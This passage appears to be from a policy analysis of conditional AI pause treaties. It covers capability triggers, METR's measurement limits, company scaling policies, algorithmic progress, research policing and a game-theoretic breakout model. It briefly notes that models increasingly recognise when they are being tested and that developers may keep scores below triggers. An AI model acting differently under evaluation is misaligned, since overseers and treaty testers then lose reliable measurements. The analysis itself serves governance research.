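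The size of the error is more worrying for a treaty than the delay. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Time horizons had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, going from 16 hours to 55 takes seven months. If a treaty had set its trigger at 16 hours with a six-month margin, its testers could have reported that a model had only just reached the trigger when it was already dangerous.

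*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, gives a higher estimate of 87 hours, which is outside METR's interval. The post notes that in Anthropic's tests the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that METR's lower bound was well below what the model could do.

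On 20 November, METR published results with much longer tasks in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), more than six months after it warned about the 16-hour ceiling. A 30-hour trigger would have been unusable for most of those months, because testers could not have said with confidence which models had reached it.

Tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are. Newsroom America reports that the November update included tasks that require judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal data show that the 80% time horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and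 October than forecasts based on METR's results implied. If a dangerous capability requires good judgement, a model near the trigger on a coding test might still be far from having that capability, and breakout would be slower than the score suggests.

The distance also depends on where a model is on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a treaty defined its margin as a multiple of the time horizon, that margin might not give the same number of months at every point on the scale.

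OpenAI's risk levels come closer to what a treaty would need, because they describe dangerous capabilities directly. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber-attack capability, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). About seven months later, on 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level. If High had been a treaty's trigger and Critical the danger, the monthly tests in the table would have started the halt with four and a half months left before Critical. The half-yearly tests would have started it four months too late.

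These are the dates of OpenAI's decisions, which may not be when the capability appeared. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High label as a precaution, so a model that clearly qualified may have come later, and the true gap may have been shorter than seven months. OpenAI also wrote the definitions and applied them to its own models, and government testers might have set both dates differently.

Even experts looking at the same model can disagree about whether a capability jump has happened. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. A treaty body would have had to settle that argument before ordering a halt, and companies could lawfully have kept training in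 the meantime.

### Early-warning triggers in company policies

Early-warning triggers are test results chosen to appear before the dangerous capability does. AI companies have used them in their own policies since 2023. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. The company aimed to set its warning tests so that a model that triggered them would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. That left a margin of 1.5 times to cover the time the tests took and whatever they missed. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached the warning level before the necessary safeguards were ready.

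OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and barred further development of any model that remained at the Critical risk level after safeguards. This was, in effect, a small capability-triggered halt that OpenAI imposed on itself.

Anthropic has since weakened its promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work that didn't meet strengthened controls. It released Astra in September with the model's most powerful cyber functions restricted. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was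 also revising its framework.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. For the threshold to be met, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

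The attempt to check this shows how hard a trigger can be to apply. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The threshold is in the middle of that range. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

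METR also looked back at the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after 15 July.

Anthropic continued training during those weeks. It finished three unreleased models (July, August–September, and September–October), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if such unreleased models are counted, since the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Treaty testers would therefore need access to models before release,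 as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes.

Access to the evidence would be sensitive between governments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speedup could give other developers a roadmap. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors might need that evidence to decide whether an American company had reached the trigger.

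Scher and Thiergart describe other problems with testing a rival's models. The testers must know they have received the right model, and both sides must protect their secrets. Some current chips can run a mutually approved test without revealing the model to the testers or the questions to the developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would hold against every state. Companies would also have a reason to keep scores below the trigger. Finke warns that developers with money at stake would work to satisfy the conditions for relaxing a limit, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve, and the same pressure would apply to the conditions for imposing one.

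A treaty could reduce some of these risks by setting several triggers for testing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends reports at regular intervals, at set levels of compute, and whenever someone detects a worrying capability. Tests at regular intervals would catch gains from better harnesses, which use no training compute. Tests at set levels of compute would catch a training run that began and ended between two scheduled tests.

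A wider margin protects against every kind of testing error, but it makes the halt begin earlier and on weaker evidence. If governments wanted a 24-month margin, they would have to stop development while the danger was still a forecast. Many who prefer a trigger to an immediate pause do so to avoid this.

### The case for a trigger

The best argument for a capability trigger is that it depends on what a model can do, for which training compute is only a proxy. Scher and Thiergart chose compute limits for their analysis partly because the ideal alternative, approving development based on a documented safety case, is hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood.

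A compute cap can also fail without a violation. Finke writes that a limit on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models. At Rahman's estimate of current algorithmic progress, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run with nine times as much compute today. A developer could eventually build a dangerous model below the cap, perhaps without anyone testing it. The MIRI draft restricts research to prevent this, but that means policing ideas as well as chips. A capability trigger would not need adjusting for such progress, because testers would judge a more efficient model by the same standard as any other.

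A trigger would also let harmless work continue. If dangerous AI turned out to be 15 years away, a strict cap imposed now could sacrifice 15 years of medical and scientific benefits, while a trigger would sacrifice little until it fired. Pausing too early can even make things worse. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a member of the plan's team warns that an early pause might use up the political support for a pause, or the lead over other developers, before either was needed. The author still thinks even a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

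These advantages depend on good tests. In 2026 the best public measure of AI autonomy was at its ceiling for more than six months, and an 11-week investigation with unusual access could not determine for certain whether one company had crossed its own threshold. A cap avoids most of this uncertainty because inspectors only have to measure computation, although the cap may be set at the wrong level.

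The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also miss some of the compute-efficient models that a trigger is supposed to catch. Its audits begin only above a compute threshold, so they would not cover a dangerous model that a developer managed to build with less compute. Lowering the threshold would help, but the institutes would then have to examine many more models, and each would take at least a week or two at METR's speed.

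## How better algorithms and AI-run research change the estimate

The breakout times so far assume that a dangerous model always takes the same amount of compute, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. This algorithmic progress shortens breakout under both kinds of agreement, but in different ways.

Better algorithms bring the compute needed to train a dangerous model down towards the cap. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP when governments sign an agreement that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the model takes about 10^26 FLOP two years later, and a violator with 100,000 H100e can train it in 32 days instead of 290. If nobody lowers the cap, a developer can eventually train the model without exceeding it.

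Better methods make a capability-triggered halt begin sooner, but they do more harm once it has begun. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply effective compute by about ten each year. If a halt begins 9.5 months before models would become dangerous at that pace, a violator needs about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If someone then leaks a method that makes training three times as efficient, the violator only has to double effective compute, which would take less than four months at the old pace. A new post-training method could be applied directly to the model that triggered the halt, while a new design for pre-training would require a new training run.

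### What the published rates measure

The most familiar estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls canonical. They estimated how quickly the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x.

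*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3x a year, but for the cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. A blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), compares both results with a guess of 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes that all three imply a halving every six to eight months. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

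Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about 6x a year for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that models never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. It also finds faster progress than earlier studies did, though its estimate is broadly consistent with theirs.

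MIRI's post finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. For each level of capability, its author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The median line gives 16x and the author's weighted average gives 60x. Unlike the 2024 paper's estimate, this range includes gains from post-training. It also measures catch-up, because it tracks the compute needed for capabilities that some model already has. Followers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

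The slower rates are the better guide to how soon developers under a cap could reach a dangerous capability that no model has had before, because there would be no model with that capability to distil. The catch-up rate is more relevant after a halt, when other companies and countries try to reproduce the model that triggered it.

All of these figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the error bars on published pre-training estimates range from 1.1x to 300x a year, because researchers have little good data and rely on doubtful statistical assumptions. Epoch AI's article acknowledges that one of its author's own papers assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and that a critic showed the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than that paper estimated. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than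 it is. The article's best guess, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. MIRI's post forecast about 20x for catch-up over the following year, with an interval of 2x to 200x.

### How long a gap lasts

If methods improve by a constant factor each year, the gap between a cap and a dangerous model closes in:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The table uses the thousandfold gap between the MIRI draft's cap and the 10^27 FLOP of the earlier examples. Its last column shows how long an overt breakout would take if a state with 100,000 H100e began it two years after signing. If the state began at signing, the breakout would take 350 days, including 60 days for the steps other than training.

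| Yearly improvement in methods | Time until the gap closes | Breakout time after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 17 years | 189 days |
| 3x | 6.3 years | 92 days |
| 6x | 3.9 years | 68 days |
| 16x | 2.5 years | 61 days |

If algorithms improve 3x a year, breakout time falls to three months more than four years before the gap closes. A state with a million chips gains less from better algorithms, because its breakout takes only 89 days at signing and can't fall below 60 unless the other steps also get faster.

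Nobody knows how large the gap really is, but each extra factor of ten adds 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x per year, but only ten months if it grows 16x.

A single rate of progress may also not apply to the whole gap. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5 is about 67 times the MIRI cap, so developers under the cap would first be catching up with existing models. At 16x a year, that takes a year and a half. Closing the remaining fifteenfold gap means reaching a capability nobody has reached, which at 3x a year takes another two and a half years, for a total of four. This estimate assumes that developers are allowed to train on the outputs of existing models, which the draft's list of approved techniques could forbid.

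### How much a halt would slow progress

All these rates come from years of almost unrestricted research. The first row of the table uses Rahman's assumption that methods would improve by 50% a year under the MIRI draft. Whether that is realistic depends largely on how heavily progress relies on large experiments.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a figure of more than 20,000. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of all the gains measured at 2023 levels of compute,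 and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Most of the measured progress may therefore come from two old discoveries that help more as training runs grow, and a run cap would stop that growth.

The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the largest figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The finding is also less reassuring about breakout than about lawful development, because a violator that trains at 10^27 FLOP gets the larger gain immediately. Tests of a new method below the cap could therefore badly understate how much it would help in a breakout.

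In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team similarly concludes from past research that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the growth of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so progress would stop if compute stopped growing. But they assume that software can't keep improving itself without more compute, and the possibility that it could is what worries people most about a halt.

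However, some evidence suggests that AI could keep improving under a compute cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100e for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models released in 2024. A cluster that small is below the MIRI draft's registration limit. Better data could be another way around a cap. Epoch AI suspects that most measured progress comes from data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models. It also notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

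A ban would also reduce the number of people doing the research. Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, informally guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if the work became a crime. How much that would slow progress is also a guess. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10% would slow the improvement in methods from 3x a year to 12% a year, and a thousandfold gap would last 63 years. But researchers duplicate each other's work, so progress may fall by less than effort does. If progress followed the square root of effort, methods would improve by 42% a year and the gap would last 20 years, which is close to Rahman's assumption.

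Past rates also depended on a fast-growing workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. A secret project could hardly recruit at that rate without attracting attention.

### When AI does the research

These guesses assume that people do the research. If an agreement permits a model that is good at AI research, copies of it could replace many of the missing researchers. The model would help more if the permitted capability level were closer to the dangerous one. Some advocates of a low limit conclude that the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model would take less time than the fifth before it.

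Suppose each fifth of the way would take six months without help from AI. If models at 60% of the way make research 1.5 times as fast, and models at 80% make it twice as fast, the fourth fifth takes four months and the last takes three. A limit at 80% then leaves three months to respond, while a limit at 60% leaves seven. Without the acceleration, those limits would leave six and twelve months.

This works only if the speed-up grows along the way, because a constant twofold speed-up would shorten both fifths equally. The speed-up also has to exceed any increase in difficulty. If the last fifth needed twice as much work as the fourth, it would take six months in the example, even with the better models.

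Researchers express this contest as a single number, the returns to AI software research. If it is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and progress could keep accelerating without more chips, while below 1 the acceleration dies out. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of 1. Some are based on software improving by only 3x a year, and a higher rate would make a self-sustaining loop more likely. The same estimates leave out the need for large experiments, which would make it less likely. The author isn't sure which correction matters more.

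The evidence from 2026 is also inconclusive. Scher writes that leading companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, but that people are still important to the process. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about 2 times as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3. A speedup of 1.3 times would make little difference to the breakout times above, while a speedup of 3 times would cut nine months of work to three.

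That assessment covers one company over a short period, which is too little to show that the pace of progress has doubled and will stay that high. Even a lasting doubling would not show that the loop is self-sustaining. The speed-up would have to keep growing with the same number of chips and staff, and the laboratories have been adding both.

How much AI-run research helps a violator depends on how it breaks out. A state that seizes its declared chips can set its best models to work on AI research immediately, although the models and their experiments would compete for the same chips. A secret project would get less help. In a reply quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the plan's modellers argue that monitoring inference would make it very hard to use the best lawful models for secret AI research. The project's hidden chips would provide about a thirtieth of the compute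 that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The modellers estimate around a 10% chance that the project would match top human experts by 2040 without being caught, and around a 50% chance that the deal itself would dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

### Policing research

An agreement that relies on slow algorithmic progress needs a way to find people who break the research rules. Scher catalogues 28 possible methods, without deciding which research to ban. Small experiments are the obvious weakness. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, so inspectors would have to look for the people doing the research instead.

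There are currently few enough relevant researchers for monitoring them to be plausible. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands worldwide. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could pay informants and offer asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher expects informants and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. International inspections have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

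This approach weakens as AI takes over the research. A secret project then needs chips and a capable model but few people, so there are fewer potential informants. AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than human experts. However, governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly if AI becomes good at research before an agreement starts.

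Known AI companies are easier to watch. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI tools could search the companies' code for banned methods without showing trade secrets to a person. Testers could also look for unexplained improvements in a company's models. Scher warns that such an improvement would only be a reason to investigate, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from its data, code and compute, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

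A review of the code for each large training run on monitored chips may be the most valuable check against breakout. A secret team could develop a better method on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use the method on a large declared cluster without showing it to inspectors. The review works only while inspectors are present, so a state could do secret research for years, obey every rule about chips, and then expel the inspectors and use what it had learned. With 100,000 chips and two years of secret progress at 50% a year, its breakout would take 189 days, while the other parties might still be planning for 350 days.

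Many of the methods need more development, especially those that verify what chips are doing. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify research restrictions. He also warns that governments could misuse the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### More chips or better methods

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan lets the world's stock of chips grow but holds back algorithmic progress, because secret projects can copy methods but not chips. Critics would instead restrict the supply of chips and accept some progress in methods.

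In an overt breakout, ten times as many chips and methods ten times as efficient shorten the training run equally, at least until the run becomes too large to divide efficiently among the chips. In a covert breakout, only better methods shorten it, provided that inspectors keep new chips out of the hidden stock. A secret project with 30,000 H100e would need 2.8 years to break out at 10^27 FLOP. If it started five years later, it would still need 2.8 years if algorithms stayed frozen, but only six months if methods improved by 50% a year and it had access to them. Plan A therefore protects better against hidden chips. A limit on chip supply protects better against seized chips, as long as methods improve more slowly than the chip stock would have grown.

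The critics doubt that governments could freeze algorithms. One of them, writing on LessWrong, imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. The company's model seems slightly smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. By the time American officials have raised the matter with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The critic thought such regulation could at most halve the speed of progress, and was more confident that governments could control chips and factories, because those are physical objects.

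Plan A's publication rule is also meant to leave companies with less to gain from racing to discover new methods. But scientists have long competed for the credit of publishing first, and one member of the project has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

The critic proposed instead destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the agreement then collapsed, the critic expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again. One of Plan A's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that someone could hide chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage if chips were plentiful elsewhere, but possibly a decisive one if they had been destroyed. The owner's methods might also be 10 to 100 times as efficient after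 ten years of secret research. The critic replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that most chips might wear out after about five years of use.

A milder version would keep existing chips and heavily restrict new ones. One contributor to Plan A thinks this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years on its own. A thousandfold gap would last 15 years only if methods improved by no more than 58% a year, and 30 years only if they improved by no more than 26% a year. Rahman's 50% would be slow enough for 15 years but not for 30.

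Forethought suggests ways to keep better methods from helping secret projects. Companies could improve their security and design software and chips together, so the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. They could also favour algorithms that work well only at large scale. The Transformer results suggest that such algorithms exist and can be very powerful. These algorithms would do little for a project with a few thousand hidden chips, but they would fully benefit a state that seized a million declared ones.

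## How compute growth during a halt shortens the response window

A halt on AI development doesn't necessarily stop anyone from buying chips. If the chip stock keeps growing, a state that breaks the halt in its third year can do the banned work faster than it could have in the first. The economist Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause and calculates how this growth affects the time available for a response.

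Gan considers two countries, one some months behind the other in AI capability. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap in capability stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes, the time it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped is the catch-up time. This is a kind of breakout time in which the prohibited thing is a model better than the rival's, whatever its absolute level of danger. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

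### Own research and diffusion

The follower progresses by doing its own research, which depends on its chips, and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion includes copying the leader's algorithms and training on the outputs of its models. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

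Let G be the gap, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops:

monthly fall in the gap = a + δ × G

If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, it reaches zero after:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G₀ ÷ a

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. Then u is 3.9, and the follower starts by gaining 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, adding only 6.6 points a month when half the gap remains, and near the end the follower gains little more than its own 3.4. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, so the leader can stop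 for twice as long as its six-month lead suggests.

Gan chose a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time to match estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and includes a guess that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculates that for a six-month lead to take a year to close, about 80% of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly.

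In the full model, progress also accelerates because more capable AI speeds up research and each country's computing power grows. When fitted to the same two estimates, the model implies that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

### How the window shrinks

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Compute therefore quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of the follower's own research. The speed of diffusion doesn't change.

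The follower needs 12.0 months to catch up if it breaks the agreement on the first day, 8.61 months if it complies for a year first, and 5.74 months if it complies for two. The visible gap between the countries is the same in all three cases. After two years, the follower's own research is four times as fast, but its catch-up time falls only by about half because diffusion provides most of its early progress.

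A fixed inspection standard can therefore become too weak during the halt. At the start of the halt, inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would leave the leader two months to respond. A year later, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found the violation.

The catch-up time measures only how long the follower takes to reach the frozen frontier. More compute would also speed up progress beyond that frontier, as Forethought warns in its critique of Plan A, the proposal Gan's model tests. If the deal broke down in 2040, an intelligence explosion would be around 600 times as fast as it would be without the compute build-up. A leader could therefore have several months to respond before the follower caught up, but almost no time afterwards.

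### The monitoring condition

Gan next asks whether both countries would join such an agreement and keep to it. The answer depends on how each values four outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values come from the following assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at a further 4, which the countries split equally if neither pulls ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

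Suppose monitoring exposes a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month, and the response window is w months. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−m × w), the same formula used earlier for the discovery of hidden chips. If inspectors catch the violator in time, the other country restarts and the two race, which is worth 1.0 to the violator. Otherwise the violator gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if:

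3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e^(−m × w) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2. Taking logarithms gives:

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter a violation. Reaching that chance takes 0.0319 findings per month when the window is 12 months, and twice that when it is six months.

Monitoring also costs money, and Gan sets the price for each country at 27 × m. Each gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings per month. An agreement has to satisfy both limits at once, which requires a window of at least:

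0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the halt, assuming the leader can restart immediately.

| Month of the halt | Response window | Findings per month needed | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
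| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a violation, but paying them would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. So Gan's end date is when the countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring. An agreement could also fail much earlier, because racing remains an equilibrium throughout. If each country expects the other to race, it will race too.

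Deterring a violation is also much easier than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% with a 12-month window, the countries would need about 0.19 findings per month, roughly three and a half times the most they would pay for. Governments that feared a rival might misjudge its own interests would probably want monitoring closer to that level, but Gan's countries wouldn't fund it even on the first day.

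### What changes the end date

The price of monitoring and the time needed to restart have large effects. The table gives the last month in which Gan's agreement holds for a planned 36-month pause.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay in restarting | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

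Halving the cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. The deterrence calculation no longer applies after the end date of 31.8, because too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

A delay shortens the agreement by more than its own length. With a two-month delay, the follower's catch-up time has to be at least 8.89 months, and it falls to that level eight months earlier. Preparing to restart quickly could therefore be very valuable, although a country that keeps a frontier programme ready to restart may appear to be preparing to cheat.

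Faster growth in computing power also ends the agreement sooner. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement holds until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The speed of AI development matters much less. Gan's baseline assumes that, without a pause, it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every scientific field. Doubling this to 36 months extends the agreement only to month 19.1.

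Making cooperation safer can also extend the agreement. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause falls by 32%. Applying that reduction to the 10% risk in the payoffs raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating a little less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5 without changing the catch-up time.

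### Why near-equals have less time

The leader in the main example has time to respond because the follower depends so heavily on copying it. A follower with more compute of its own would slow down less as the gap closed, and its own research would speed up as its chip stock grew. If it were still six months behind but got only 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, the window would start at 7.6 months and the agreement would end after 2.5 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months. Because that is shorter than the critical window, the agreement could not start at the baseline cost of monitoring, though it could at half that cost.

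If the two countries have equally capable models, the catch-up time is zero, since any secret progress puts the violator ahead. Gan therefore uses a different measure for equals, the time a violator needs to gain a decisive lead. Let Δ be the size of that lead, measured as the progress a country would make in the first Δ months of development at full speed. If γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed and the violation starts in month d of the halt, the window is:

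window = (1 ÷ γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γ × Δ) − 1) × e^(−γ × d)]

Research speed doubles every 12 months, so γ is 0.0578 and e^(γ × 12) is 2. For a decisive lead of 12 months, the first bracket inside the logarithm is 2 − 1 = 1. The window at the start of the halt is ln(2) ÷ 0.0578 = 12 months. After a year, e^(−γ × d) is one half, and the window is ln(1.5) ÷ 0.0578 = 7.02 months. After two years, it is ln(1.25) ÷ 0.0578 = 3.86 months. The window falls below the critical window at month 12.4, six and a half months earlier than in the main example.

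The response window shrinks faster when the violator is already level with its rival than when it is a follower. A level violator has nothing to learn from its rival, so all its progress comes from its own research, which speeds up as chips accumulate. If a six-month lead were decisive, the agreement could never start, but it would last until month 22.8 if only an 18-month lead were decisive.

The leader in the main example could cheat too. Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months, but if that window shrinks with compute in the same way, it becomes the shorter of the two and the main example also ends at month 12.4.

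Plan A would probably bring the two countries closer to the equal case. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China 8%, but by 2040 their shares would be 35% and 20%. Nearly all research would also be public. If each country used the same share of its chips for research, Gan's square-root rule would put China's research speed at 32% of America's before the deal and 76% in 2040. The follower in the main example has only 13% of the leader's research speed, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Even the pre-deal 32% falls between two of Gan's cases, in which the agreement ends at month 8.0 and month 2.5. The comparison is loose, since China might split its chips among many companies, but it suggests that the 18.9-month figure is based on an unusually weak follower.

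### Testing the assumptions

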